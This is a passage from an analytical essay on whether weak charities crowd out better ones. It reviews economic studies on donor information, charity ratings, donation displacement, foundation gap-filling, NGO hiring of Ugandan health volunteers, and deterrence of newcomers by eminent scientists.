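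Rose-Ackerman's model also implies a limit on how far one gift can lead to another. A charity that already mails as many brochures as it profitably can would gain nothing by spending a new donation on more, so g in the first section's formula, the later income per dollar given, would be close to zero after fundraising costs. But a first gift to a start-up that cannot yet afford a mailing list might bring in several times its value. The growth premise is therefore more plausible for a small charity short of cash, like the start-ups Karnofsky warned about, than for a large one with an established fundraising department.

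### Larger gifts and the people they attract

In the models so far, founders set a charity's quality before it receives money. *When warm glow burns* (Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier, 2014) considers whether money also changes who runs charities. In its model, people choose between starting a firm and starting a nonprofit. Half of them care about the cause and half care only about their own income. Donors cannot monitor how managers use the money, and all nonprofits receive an equal share of donations. Managers who care about the cause spend their whole share on it, while the others take it all as salary.

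The result follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the good a nonprofit does equals the square root of its income, and that motivated managers value their job by the good they do, while unmotivated managers value it by the nonprofit's income. If each nonprofit receives 0.25 units of donations, running one is worth 0.5 to a motivated person and 0.25 to an unmotivated one. If a firm would pay either of them 0.4, only the motivated person chooses the nonprofit. If each nonprofit receives 4 units and a firm would pay 3, running a nonprofit is worth 2 to the motivated person and 4 to the unmotivated one, so only the unmotivated person chooses it.

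Foreign aid can therefore help up to a point and then do harm. At first, motivated managers do more with more money. Once donations per nonprofit pass a threshold, unmotivated people replace those managers. In one version of the model the sector's total output falls to zero, and in another it falls only partway. If donations grow further still, some motivated people return and output begins to rise again.

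Aldashev and colleagues cite evidence that managers take some of the extra money. Fisman and Hubbard (2005) found that in American states with weaker oversight of nonprofits, managers' pay followed donations more closely. Frumkin and Keating (2001) found that chief executives earned significantly more at nonprofits with spare cash. These findings support the assumption that managers can divert money, but they do not show that generous funding attracted a different kind of manager. A nonprofit with more money may also be larger and harder to run, which would justify some of the higher pay.

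The model assumes that donations do not depend on performance. If donors gave more when they expected the sector to do better work, the equilibrium in which unmotivated people run every nonprofit would disappear, although very large donations would still attract many of them. Public funding from taxes could also help under certain conditions, by increasing the number of nonprofits so much that each received less. *Small is Beautiful* (Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier, 2018), the published version, keeps the main result. It also considers monitoring by other nonprofits as a remedy, and presents case studies of nongovernmental organisations in developing countries and of humanitarian emergencies.

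In this account, the organisation becomes weak after the money arrives, which reverses the order in the growth premise. The advice for donors also changes, because Aldashev and colleagues would prefer many nonprofits with modest budgets. Under Krasteva and Yildirim's model, a small number of charities is better, and two may provide enough competition. Both may be right about different causes, but a donor has to know whether the problem in their cause is too many charities or too much money per charity.

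### When donors know which charity is better

These explanations all rely on donors being ignorant or indifferent, but a weak charity can keep its income even when every donor knows that another is better. This can happen because many charities cannot do anything until they have paid for an office, a laboratory or core staff. *Are Donors Afraid of Core Costs?* (Perroni, Pogrebna and colleagues, 2019) shows that donors then have to guess what other donors will do.

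In their example, three donors each have one unit of money. The better charity has fixed costs of 2 units and achieves 1.1 if all three donors give to it, but nothing if even one gives elsewhere. The worse charity has fixed costs of 1.5 units and achieves 1 with three donors and about 0.33 with two. If each donor thinks there is a one in nine chance that any other donor will give elsewhere, the better charity has a slightly higher expected result, 0.87 compared with 0.86. If the chance is one in five, the worse charity has the higher expected result, 0.75 compared with 0.72.

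Incumbents also have an advantage because donors who are unsure what others will do expect them to keep giving as before. Perroni and colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose between charities with different fixed costs. Participants often failed to coordinate on the more efficient charity, and potential competitors anticipated this when deciding whether to enter. This failure to coordinate can also help a newcomer, since a less efficient group with low fixed costs may win donors from a better incumbent with high ones.

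Of these models, this one comes closest to the fear that an established weak group keeps out a better newcomer. The problem it describes is also the hardest to solve by publishing information. But the model applies only if fixed costs are large compared with what any one donor gives. Otherwise, a better charity could do useful work with its first donation, without support from other donors.

### How many donors compare charities

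Donors say they care about results much more often than they look into them. Krasteva and Yildirim cite a 2010 Hope Consulting survey of 4,000 Americans with incomes above 80,000 dollars. In the survey, 85 per cent said they cared about a charity's performance when they gave, but only 35 per cent of donors researched any of their gifts in a year. This research may only involve looking at the charity's website, and fewer people compare charities. Marginal Revolution's *How much are charities a scam?*, a blog post on the published version of the model, mentions a study in which over 90 per cent of donors claimed to care about quality but only about 3 per cent sought out the highest-rated charity for a given task.

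Donors reported these habits themselves, and people tend to exaggerate behaviour they think well of, so the true shares may be lower. In an experiment that Krasteva and Yildirim also cite, Fong and Oberholzer-Gee (2011) let people pay for information about who would receive their gift, and only a third were willing to.

However, the 3 per cent of donors who look for the best charity may supply a substantial share of a cause's income. Krasteva and Yildirim (2013) point out that information is more useful to someone who is considering a larger gift. If these donors gave, to invent a ratio, ten times as much as other donors on average, they would supply about 24 per cent of the money.

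A donor who doesn't research organisations may also be making a sensible choice. *Collective reputations*, a study of American charities, classes many of their services as credence goods, whose quality a donor cannot verify even after paying. Someone giving 50 dollars to a group that campaigns against corruption could spend a weekend reading about it and still not know whether it achieves anything. Better information would change this donor's behaviour only if it could settle that question.

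### Ratings and donations

Independent ratings make charities easier to check, so they can help test whether donors lack information or don't use it. In *Charity Ratings*, Yörük (2016) studied 5,400 charities that Charity Navigator rated between 2007 and 2010. He compared charities whose underlying scores fell just above and just below the threshold for another star. These charities should be nearly identical apart from the star, so any difference in donations is probably due to it. Simply comparing three-star and four-star charities would be misleading, since a well-managed charity may earn both better ratings and more donations.

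An extra star in a charity's rating had a minor and often insignificant effect on donations to charities in general, but it raised donations to relatively small charities by 19.5 per cent, or about 97,500 dollars a year for a charity that receives 500,000. A likely reason is that donors already have an opinion of a famous charity, while the stars may be all they know about an obscure one.

This is better evidence than the earlier studies Yörük reviews, which mostly compared charities without using the thresholds. Their estimates vary widely. Gordon and colleagues (2009) found a 39 per cent increase in donations per star among 405 charities, and Grant (2010) found between 3 and 8 per cent. Szper and Prakash (2011) found no significant relationship, but they studied only 51 charities in Washington State. Sloan (2009) studied a scheme that told donors whether New York charities met a set of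 accountability standards. Passing was associated with higher contributions, but failing made no significant difference. If donors often don't give less after a bad rating, a weak charity can fail an assessment and keep its income.

Yörük's estimate that gaining a star raised donations by 19.5 per cent may be too high. Mayo found that charities push their scores over the thresholds, and a charity that works to gain a star may also work harder at fundraising that year, which would account for part of the increase.

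The stars reflected a charity's finances, not its results, so donors who ignored them were not necessarily ignoring quality. The same limitation applies to Frumkin and Kim (2001), who studied whether donors reward nonprofits that appear efficient. According to Yörük's summary, nonprofits that reported low administrative costs were no more successful over time at raising money from individuals, foundations or companies than nonprofits that looked less efficient. Frumkin and Kim concluded that economising may not always be the best strategy. Donors may have recognised that administrative costs are a poor measure, or they may have taken no interest at all, and the finding is consistent with both.

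The rating studies support the growth premise for large, well-known charities, whose donations hardly change with their star ratings. For small charities, the studies suggest that donors would act on evidence if they received it in a simple form.

### Showing donors the evidence

Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested this more directly in *The effect of effectiveness* (2017). Freedom from Hunger, an American anti-poverty charity, mailed appeals that told the story of one person it had helped. Some donors also received a discussion of scientific research on the programme's impact. In the full sample, adding the research did not affect whether people gave or how much.

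Recent donors responded in opposite ways, which the average does not show. Seeing the research made those who had previously made large gifts more likely to give, and those who had made small gifts less likely. Karlan and Wood suggest that larger donors care more about what the gift achieves, while smaller donors give for the feeling of helping, which a passage about research may interrupt. The explanation is plausible, but the difference between these subgroups deserves less confidence than the overall result.

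The experiment also concerns good news about a charity that people already supported. To test the growth premise properly, a charity would have to tell some of its donors that its programme had failed, and few charities would agree to do that. For now, the closest evidence is Sloan's finding that a failed assessment had no significant effect.

### Whether a few careful funders are enough

If a few large donors check charities, most other donors may not need to. A foundation that gives 5 million dollars a year can afford to employ someone to read evaluations and visit projects, and a charity that wants its money has to satisfy that person. Krasteva and Yildirim's model supports this objection to the growth premise, since more informed money raises the expected quality of the best charity. Donors who choose at random also benefit, because they sometimes choose the best charity.

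A careful funder can also influence money it does not control. Vesterlund (2003), cited by Krasteva and Yildirim, showed that a large early gift can signal a charity's quality to other donors. An intermediary can also influence donors by deciding which charities they see first. On GlobalGiving, an online donation platform, a place on the first page of listings is worth far more than one on page 11. Gunther (2015), in *Global Giving*, describes how the platform tries to direct more money to charities that do "the right things".

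Large funders are especially useful for overcoming fixed costs. In the example with three donors, suppose a foundation pays the better charity's fixed costs of 2 units. Each further unit given to that charity then achieves 1.1, whatever the other donors do, so nobody has a reason to give to the worse one. Perroni and colleagues recommend government grants for core costs for this reason. A foundation could make the same grant without having to prove to an auditor that it chose correctly.

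A funder can build up a good charity more easily than it can shrink a bad one. If a weak charity raises 900,000 dollars of its 1 million dollar budget from thousands of casual donors, a foundation that withdraws the other 100,000 does little damage, and the casual donors may never hear about it. A research group that depends on the same foundation for 600,000 dollars would have to change or close. Careful funders can therefore discipline charities much more easily in causes that depend on a few large grants than in causes that depend on public appeals.

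In a cause with one dominant funder, a mistaken grant from that funder can help a weak organisation more than many careless small gifts, because other donors take it as a sign that the funder has checked the organisation.

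## Whether one charity's donations come at another's expense

A weak organisation can keep its donors for decades without taking money from its rivals if those donors would never have given to the rivals. Whether charities compete for donations therefore depends on where an extra donation comes from. At one extreme, people decide how much to give each year and then divide it among charities, so every dollar one charity gains is a dollar another loses. Someone who tithes behaves like this. At the other extreme, people give whenever an appeal moves them, regardless of what they gave last month, and every dollar a charity raises is new.

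Most donors probably take part of an extra gift to one charity from what they would have given to others. Suppose an appeal from a malaria charity leads a household to give it 100 dollars more than usual, and the household gives 30 dollars less to other charities that year. Displacement is then 30 per cent, and the household's total giving rises by 70 dollars. Displacement would be 100 per cent if the household had a fixed budget for giving, and zero if the whole gift were new. It can even be negative, if the appeal makes the household more willing to give to other charities as well.

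This percentage covers donations lost by all other charities, whereas the displacement share from the first section counts only money that a better group in the same cause would have received. Of the 30 dollars, perhaps 10 would have gone to other malaria charities, and 5 of those to a better one, which makes the displacement share 0.05. An estimate that covers all charities will therefore usually overstate the displacement share, but it can also understate it. If the household gives 20 dollars less to a rival malaria charity and 20 dollars more to a hospital, its total giving to other charities is unchanged, even though the rival has lost 20 dollars.

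Donors can also change when they give. Suppose the household gives a food bank 200 dollars every December, but one year a famine appeal in March prompts it to send the food bank its 200 dollars early. The food bank receives the same amount over the year, but someone who looked only at March would think the appeal had helped it, and someone who looked only at December would think it had lost 200 dollars.

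### The same households over several years

Households that give more to one cause tend to give more to others, because some people are richer or more generous. A simple comparison between households therefore hides any substitution between causes. To avoid this problem, Reinstein (2009), in *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?*, compared each household's giving across three waves of a national survey. The survey asked 3,485 American households what they had given to religion, health, education, people in need of basic necessities, combined funds such as the United Way, and other causes.

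Households that gave more to one cause also tended to give more to each of the others. When Reinstein compared the same household's giving across years, allowing for income and the tax treatment of gifts, the correlations between causes were all lower and many were negative. For example, in years when a household gave unusually large amounts to health causes, it tended to give slightly less to the needy (a correlation of −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1).

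A correlation this weak is still informative, because a pay rise not recorded in the survey would push all of a household's gifts up together. Spending on restaurant meals rose with almost every kind of giving, which suggests that such unrecorded changes occur. If gifts to two causes move in opposite directions anyway, the household is probably substituting one for the other. A positive correlation proves much less, since it might come entirely from an unrecorded pay rise.

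The pattern depended on how much people gave. The correlation between religious gifts and all other gifts was −0.10 among households that had declared over $1,000 of donations in 1998, and 0.08 among smaller givers. When Reinstein accounted for each household appearing several times in the data, most of the results for givers as a whole became too uncertain to rely on, but several of those for large givers held up. The published version, *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (Reinstein 2011), adds the 2007 wave and again finds the negative correlations mainly among larger donors.

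Households did not seem to drop one cause to take up another. Among those that began giving to health causes and also changed whether they gave to the needy, 237 started giving to the needy and 135 stopped. So people who already support two causes may give less to one when they give more to the other, but people who start giving to one cause more often start than stop giving to another.

We cannot calculate from these correlations what share of the donations to one charity would otherwise have gone to another. They also concern very broad causes, so a household that moved 500 dollars from one cancer charity to another would show no change. Reinstein noted this limit and suggested that richer data might show whether a gift to one cause supporting the needy displaces a gift to a similar cause.

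### Tornadoes and disaster appeals

Measuring displacement directly requires an event that raises giving to one cause and affects giving to others only through that increase. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes strike unpredictably, and most of their damage is local. Deryugina and Marx looked at tax deductions for donations by people in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, who had heard about the disaster without suffering from it.

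Each death raised these donations by about 2.2 million dollars. If people had only moved money between charities, the total would not have changed, so the finding counts against a fixed budget for giving. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.1 million dollars and a usual 95 per cent range from just above zero to over 4 million. The data cover only people who itemise their tax deductions, who make up about 30 per cent of households but account for roughly 84 per cent of individual giving.

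Total giving can rise even if some donations are displaced, so Deryugina and Marx also examined the income of charities near the donors. This income should have fallen if donors had funded tornado relief by giving less to local museums and schools, but they found no detectable fall. In an earlier draft, they estimated a smaller rise in donations, of just over 1 million dollars per death, and ruled out displacement of more than 16 per cent from these local charities.

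The study cannot show what happened to charities in other states. It also cannot detect donations moving between two charities in the donors' own town, because a gain at one cancels a loss at the other. For example, the figures would not show a weak food bank taking money from a better one across the street.

People's own accounts of their giving fit the result. Deryugina and Marx cite a survey in which nearly 80 per cent of American households said that giving to disaster relief had not affected their other donations. But they point out that people may not like to admit that they gave less to something else.

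British data can distinguish donors switching between charities from donors changing when they give. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) studies people with accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, which the paper compares to checking accounts used only for donations. The accounts recorded gifts to every charity, week by week. The main events studied were six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for 13 large relief charities.

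Donations to the committee and its members rose sharply after an appeal, returned to normal within about 14 weeks, and did not later fall below normal. Donations to all other charities also rose at first, then fell by enough to cancel the increase. People had apparently sent gifts early that they would have made anyway. With only the first month of data, disaster appeals would have appeared to help other charities. Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, told Civil Society that the net effect on other charities was zero (*Large fundraising appeals do not 'cannibalise' other donations, according to new study*). The team found the same for televised appeals such as Children in Need.

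Reinstein's online chapter *Are charities in competition?* reports that a 2017 draft estimated that donations to the relief charities rose by about 71 per cent over the period, while donations to other charities fell by 0.8 per cent, with a margin of error from a 4 per cent fall to a rise of more than 2 per cent. But the other charities probably received much more money to begin with, so a small percentage fall could still offset much of the relief charities' gain. If donors would normally have given 100,000 pounds to the relief charities and 1 million pounds to everyone else, the relief charities would gain 71,000 pounds. A fall of 0.8 per cent would cost the others 8,000 pounds, or 11 per cent of that gain, and a fall of 4 per cent would cost them 40,000 pounds, or more than half of it. The result still rules out a fixed budget, but substantial displacement remains possible.

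The study also groups the 13 relief charities together. If one had gained entirely at another's expense, the group's total donations would have stayed the same.

### Charities that ask side by side

Theories of giving mostly suggest that a gift to one charity should reduce giving to similar charities the most. A donor who wants hungry people in their town to be fed has little reason to give less to a hospital because they gave to a food bank, but may well give less to a second food bank. People who tithe are an exception because they give a fixed share of their income, so a gift to any charity leaves less for the others. People who give only when asked are another, since they may not cut any gifts.

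Laboratory experiments support this. In Reinstein's *Substitution Between (and Motivations for) Charitable Contributions* (2007), participants chose between real charities under varying conditions. When a change in conditions raised gifts to one charity, gifts to the others fell by 37 per cent of the increase, or by 80 per cent of it where participants continued to give to both charities. Substitution was stronger between charities with similar purposes, such as UNICEF and Care. Reinstein's online chapter, citing the published work, puts the overall figure at about 50 per cent.

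The chapter also reports that some participants behaved as if they had a fixed budget for giving, while others never substituted one charity for another. The 37 per cent average therefore describes few donors, and a weak charity's effect on its rivals would depend on which kind of donor it attracted.

The laboratory figures are not a direct guide to ordinary giving. Participants faced several charities within minutes and could easily compare them. The chapter adds that people may act in an experiment as they think they should, which is perhaps not how they respond to appeals that come months apart.

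For a more natural example, the chapter describes a study by Cairns and Slonim (2011) of Catholic Masses where the congregation expected a second collection. The second collection raised 7,695 dollars and reduced the first by 1,708 dollars, or 22 per cent of the amount the second raised, so more than three quarters of that money was new. This may be close to the most displacement that a church would see from an extra appeal, because the two requests came within an hour of each other.

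In another study in the chapter, by Donkers, van Diepen and Franses (2017), leading Dutch charities sent extra letters to their existing donors. Each extra letter brought in 1.81 euros and cost other charities 0.10 euros for every regular letter they sent that week. The chapter puts the revenue lost to competition at 10 per cent, but the margins of error are wide enough to include zero.

School fundraising tests the argument more directly, because many nearly identical requests compete for the same donors. In *Does fundraising create new giving?*, Meer (2017) studied DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for things their classes need. Some requests qualified for a matching grant, which adds to whatever a donor gives. Eligibility depended entirely on features that Meer could observe, so he could separate the effect of the match from the appeal of the request itself.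 According to the online chapter, a match increased funding for the request that had it and did not significantly affect donations to others.

In an earlier paper, Meer (2014) found that a request was less likely to reach its target when it had more competition. Both findings can be true. A match may attract people who would otherwise have kept their money, while an ordinary extra request may only divide the existing donors among more teachers. If so, the rivalry premise is weaker for a charity that grows by offering donors something new than for one that grows by sending the same appeal as others.

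A charity can easily count the people who click on its advertisement, but not what they would have given to other charities. To get around this, Adena and Hager (2025), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postal codes either to receive Save the Children fundraising videos on Facebook or to receive none. They then compared changes in donations to Save the Children and to other charities in each area. This comparison includes donations from viewers who ignore the advertisement but send a bank transfer a week later, and it can detect money diverted from other charities.

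### Why the results differ

In *The Altruism Budget*, Gee and Meer (2019) call the evidence on whether giving is fixed or flexible "decidedly mixed" (quoted in Deryugina and Marx). Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies look at different donors over different lengths of time.

Reinstein suggests that small givers mostly respond to temporary appeals, while large givers have settled views about several charities and feel that a gift to one partly meets their wish to help. Another possible explanation is that a household that gives nothing to health charities cannot give them any less, so it cannot show substitution away from them. Many small givers are in this position, since for each non-religious cause, most households in his sample gave nothing in a given year.

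The growth premise is most plausible for casual donors, who rarely check results, but they also seem the least likely to cut one gift to pay for another, which is a difficulty for the whole argument. Large donors substitute more, and in Karlan and Wood's mailing experiment they were also the ones who gave more readily after seeing evidence of impact. A weak organisation should therefore do the most damage where committed donors cannot judge results even if they try, as in some kinds of research.

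Requests that arrive close together displace more donations than requests that are months apart, although it is unclear how close they have to be. To test this, Reinstein and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2020, described in the online chapter, that varied the delay before people were asked to give again. They found some displacement, but mixed evidence on whether a longer delay reduced it. A delay could make people more willing to give again, because the satisfaction of having given may fade, or less willing, because the feeling that they ought to act consistently with their last gift may also fade.

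Karnofsky feared a somewhat different process. Disaster appeals are brief and dramatic, and donors then go back to their usual charities, whereas a weak organisation that grows for ten years may become one of those usual charities. If it persuades someone to donate monthly and include it in their will, it competes for the part of a household's giving that is most like a fixed budget. But over those ten years it may also turn people who never gave into regular donors, some of whom will later support its rivals.

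Donations to a charity may also replace political donations. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues combined records from the American Red Cross with records of political donations and found that people substitute one kind of giving for the other. In a laboratory experiment, information about the importance of charitable giving raised gifts to charity and reduced gifts to politics. If a cause depends on both research and political campaigns, a charity might gain money that would otherwise have gone to a campaign, and a study of charities alone would not include that loss.

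### Displacement within one cause

The argument depends on how much money a group takes from others working on the same problem, which few of these studies measure. The studies of household surveys, tornadoes and disaster appeals all concern the movement of donations between causes. They show that total giving is not fixed, but their results would be the same if similar charities were taking most of their growth from one another. The laboratory comparison of UNICEF with Care and the study of requests on DonorsChoose come closer to measuring this, but their results conflict.

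The table shows how much these estimates would matter if they did apply within a cause. Under the first section's formula, with two dollars of later income for each dollar given, a gift does net harm when the displacement share exceeds 1.5 divided by the better group's advantage. For each estimated share, the table gives the advantage above which a gift would do net harm, assuming that all the displaced money would have gone to a single better group.

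| Estimate | Displacement | How many times as good the better group must be before the gift does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Most that Deryugina and Marx's draft allows for charities near the donors | 16% | 9.4 |
| Second collection at Mass | 22% | 6.8 |
| Reinstein's laboratory study, all choices | 37% | 4.1 |
| The same study, where people gave to both charities | 80% | 1.9 |

If displacement is as low as it appears outside the laboratory, a weaker charity therefore does harm only when the charity losing donations is far better. Donors can seldom be confident that one research group is that much better than another, so in research the argument would hold only if displacement were closer to the laboratory figure for people who give to both charities.

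The table is harder to apply when the better group is small or new. A group with an income of 50,000 dollars cannot lose more than that, however large its weak rival becomes. These studies also leave out groups that were deterred from entering the field, so they provide evidence about competition between established charities but very little about newcomers.

### When a foundation fills the gap

The studies so far are mostly about households. In some causes, one foundation supplies much of the money, so the effect of a small gift depends on how that foundation responds.

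Suppose a foundation has $1 million a year to divide between two groups working on the same cause. It thinks the weak group should have a total budget of $500,000, and it gives the rest of its money to the better group, which could use much more. Casual donors already give the weak group $100,000, so the foundation adds $400,000 and gives the better group $600,000. If someone then gives the weak group another $50,000, the foundation cuts its own grant to that group to $350,000 and gives the better group $650,000. The weak group's budget is still $500,000, and the better group has gained the full $50,000.

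The same response by a foundation can reverse crowding-out. Suppose the 50,000 dollars helps the weak group raise another 100,000 later, of which 60,000 would otherwise have gone to the better group. As before, the better group does 4 units of good with each dollar and the weak group does 1. Without a foundation, the weak group gains 150,000 dollars and the better group loses 60,000, so the cause loses 90,000 units overall. If the foundation fills the gap, it takes back all 150,000 dollars from the weak group and gives them to the better group. The better group then gains 90,000 dollars overall, enough to do 360,000 units of good.

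| How the foundation responds | Change in weak group's income | Change in better group's income | Effect on the cause (units of good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no foundation | +150,000 | −60,000 | −90,000 |
| It fills the weak group's gap and gives the rest to the better group | 0 | +90,000 | +360,000 |
| It matches outside gifts to the weak group with money from the better group's grant | +300,000 | −210,000 | −540,000 |

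A foundation can end up matching outside gifts without intending to. Some large funders avoid paying more than half of a group's budget so that the group doesn't depend on them. If such a funder wants to give the weak group more and is held back only by this rule, every outside dollar allows it to give one more. A gift can then do harm even if the weak group never raises any later income. The first section's formula ruled this out because it omitted the foundation. A 50,000 dollar gift would bring the weak group 100,000 and cost the better group 50,000, for a net loss of 100,000 units.

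The result also changes if the foundation fills the better group's funding gap and gives the weak group nothing. When the weak group draws 60,000 dollars away from the better group's donors, the foundation replaces the money, so the loss falls on whatever it would otherwise have funded instead of on the better group. If that is a third group in the same cause that does 2 units of good per dollar, the cause loses 120,000 units there and gains 150,000 from the weak group's extra work, for a net gain of 30,000. If the foundation takes the money from an unrelated cause, that cause bears the whole loss. In either case, the weak group should be compared with the foundation's least valuable grant, and the quality of the better group no longer matters.

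Gap-filling protects the cause from a weak group's growth only if the foundation already funds that group and so has a grant to withdraw. The foundation must also notice the group's new income and spend the freed money on the same cause. A foundation with a minimum standard for grants and no fixed annual budget might keep the money until a good enough project appears, in which case the cause would receive it years later or not at all.

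Donors and foundations also have reasons to mislead each other. A donor who knows a foundation will fund a group anyway can give elsewhere, so a foundation that wants others to share the cost may keep its plans vague. The donor then cannot tell which row of the table applies.

A donor who withholds money in protest faces the same uncertainty. If the donor refuses to give the weak group 50,000 dollars and the foundation fills the gap, the weak group ends up no smaller, and the foundation's grant to the better group shrinks by 50,000 dollars.

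## Competition for staff, attention and reputation

A weak organisation may hold back better groups even if it raises all its money from new donors. It might hire the specialists they need, control access to officials and data, damage the reputation of the whole cause, or lead founders and funders to think that it is already dealing with the problem. A foundation can replace lost money within weeks, but replacing an experienced epidemiologist or regaining a minister's trust takes longer.

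### Hiring scarce specialists

Hiring harms a cause only where skilled people are scarce and slow to train, and where the person hired would have done more good for the cause in their old job. If a malaria charity hires a nurse from a clinic in a district with three nurses, the post may stay empty for a year, whereas a clinic in a city with 200 unemployed nurses could fill it within days. Hiring can help the cause if better pay attracts people who had been doing something else.

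International agencies can often outbid local employers. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a financial assistant earned 87 dollars a month from the government and 583 dollars from an American non-governmental organisation (NGO), according to figures cited in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020). Ashraf Ghani, a former finance minister of Afghanistan, complained that aid organisations had taken his best people within six months by offering them 40 to 100 times what he could pay.

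Deserranno and colleagues studied what such hiring does to a public service. Around 2009, the Ugandan government tried to recruit volunteers in every rural village to visit homes with young children or pregnant women, give health advice and hand out basic medicines. A year later, it had a volunteer in only 73 of the 127 villages in the study. In June 2010, a large international NGO started a similar programme in 66 of the 127 villages, which one of the researchers picked at random. Its workers were also part-time, but they earned about $19 a month by selling soap, fortified oil and other products on their visits.

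By the end of 2012, the NGO had about one worker in each village it had entered. In villages that had no government volunteer beforehand, the share of households that received care from any health worker rose by 31 percentage points. In villages that did have one, the NGO hired the volunteer about half the time, and the share fell by 14 points, or almost a quarter.

The researchers also separated the villages by whom the NGO hired.

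| Before the NGO came | Whom the NGO hired | Change in share of households receiving care (percentage points) | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer | A new worker | +33 | −84 |
| One government volunteer | That volunteer | −24 | +64 |
| One government volunteer | Someone else | +7 | −39 |

The first row is the most reliable, because the NGO entered a random selection of these villages. The other two depend on whom the NGO hired, and it tended to hire the volunteer in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways. The 7-point rise could also be due to chance.

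Care got worse even when the same person kept working in the same village, probably because the NGO paid its workers for selling products but not for providing health care. Separate surveys suggest that its workers spent 3 to 5 hours a week on free health services, compared with about 10 hours for government volunteers. The volunteers who applied to the NGO were also more likely than the others to say that money mattered most to them in a job.

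The hiring may have harmed schools as well. In villages with no government volunteer, the NGO's arrival made the local school 5 percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. Deserranno and colleagues suspect the NGO had hired teachers part-time, but they had no data on the teachers.

Even so, the NGO probably improved health care on the whole. When the two main estimates are weighted by the number of villages, the share of households receiving care rose by 7 percentage points. If the NGO hired the volunteer in exactly half of the villages that had one, the figures in the table imply about 31 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births across the 66 villages. This rough calculation leaves out the schools, but it shows how the rivalry premise can hold in some places while the size premise, that the loss exceeds the good the organisation does, fails overall.

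The study is an imperfect guide to competition between charities. The NGO's rival was a government service that did not pay its workers and had no money to recruit replacements, whereas a charity that lost a researcher would at least advertise the post. The NGO was also large and reputable, so the study is about the effects of hiring and pay and provides little evidence about weak accountability. Because the NGO expanded to every village after 2012, nobody can tell whether the supply of health workers would eventually have grown to meet demand.

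In the published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025) report that the NGO often hired the government's worker where skilled labour was scarce. Where it was relatively abundant, the NGO hired a second person and added to the government's health care. A research field with a dozen experts is probably more like the villages where skilled labour was scarce.

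### When others think the problem is in hand

An established organisation can deter newcomers without taking staff from them, if founders and funders believe it already covers the problem and either don't notice that it is doing badly or doubt that they could compete with it. Weak accountability makes poor performance easier to miss, because nobody publishes the results that would reveal it.

People who don't know about the incumbent may duplicate its work. In Uganda, no central list showed which villages had a government volunteer, so the NGO could not have systematically avoided those villages.

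Deterrence is easier to study in science than among charities, because journals and grant records show who enters a field and when. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked to about 31,000 similar subfields whose own eminent scientists were still alive. If the scientists who died had been keeping other people out, newcomers should have arrived faster after the deaths.

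Relative to the other subfields, the number of papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent. After five years, the increase offset the decline. The extra papers came mainly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent.

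The scientists had seldom kept anyone out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that assessed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a leader in the field. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the death of a scientist with above-median citations, compared with 4 per cent after the death of one with below-median citations.

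This is good evidence that a dominant incumbent can keep out people who would do valuable work, but much weaker evidence that a cause gains overall when the incumbent goes. The deaths changed who worked on a question, and with what ideas, more clearly than they changed the amount of work. The newcomers published no more in total than they otherwise would have, because they wrote fewer papers on other subjects. Total publications in the affected subfields rose by about 5 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

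The famous scientists deterred others because they were very good, and Azoulay and colleagues think the scientists' careers were probably a net benefit to society. A weak charity would deter others only if outsiders mistook its fame for competence, or thought its donors would never leave. Entry is also cheaper for established scientists, who already have a laboratory and salary when they write a paper in a new subfield. Someone starting a charity may need a year's funding first, so better charities might appear slowly even after a weak one closed.

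### Control of officials, data and partners

Suppose a health ministry agrees to share its hospital records with one charity and refuses all later requests because it already has a partner. If the charity does nothing useful with the records, a better group cannot take its place by raising more money or hiring better staff. The charity can block others this way only if access is scarce, the charity has some control over who else gets it, and rivals cannot get the records elsewhere. If the ministry published the records, the charity could no longer keep other groups from using them.

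An organisation can also take up officials' time without trying to control access to them. An official who sets aside five hours a month for outside groups may use four of them meeting a charity that has nothing useful to offer. 80,000 Hours points out that every new organisation in a field adds to the time the others need for coordination, and that trust is harder to maintain in a large or changing group.

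Azoulay and colleagues found some evidence that a leading scientist's co-authors may act as gatekeepers after the scientist dies. Among the more cited scientists, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 per cent after the death where few or none of the co-authors had served on grant panels, but showed no detectable rise where more of them had. Entry by outsiders was also weaker where the co-authors wrote many editorials, a rough sign of influence over journals, or held a large share of the subfield's grants. These are only correlations, and fields with well-placed co-authors may also have been healthier, leaving outsiders fewer neglected questions.

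Gatekeeping sometimes benefits a cause. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it may help a new field build on shared methods. A ministry may also deal with only one charity because another charity once carelessly leaked patients' records. Before blaming the chosen charity for excluding others, a donor would need to know whether any excluded group would have made better use of access to the ministry.

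### When one group discredits the cause

If people judge a whole cause by one organisation, that organisation's mistakes can leave the others with less money and fewer recruits. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a founder who visits every wealthy donor interested in a new idea before thinking through the objections. The donors turn the founder down and become less willing to meet anyone else with a similar plan. In research, a young field may lose its most promising students if the first papers they read are mediocre.

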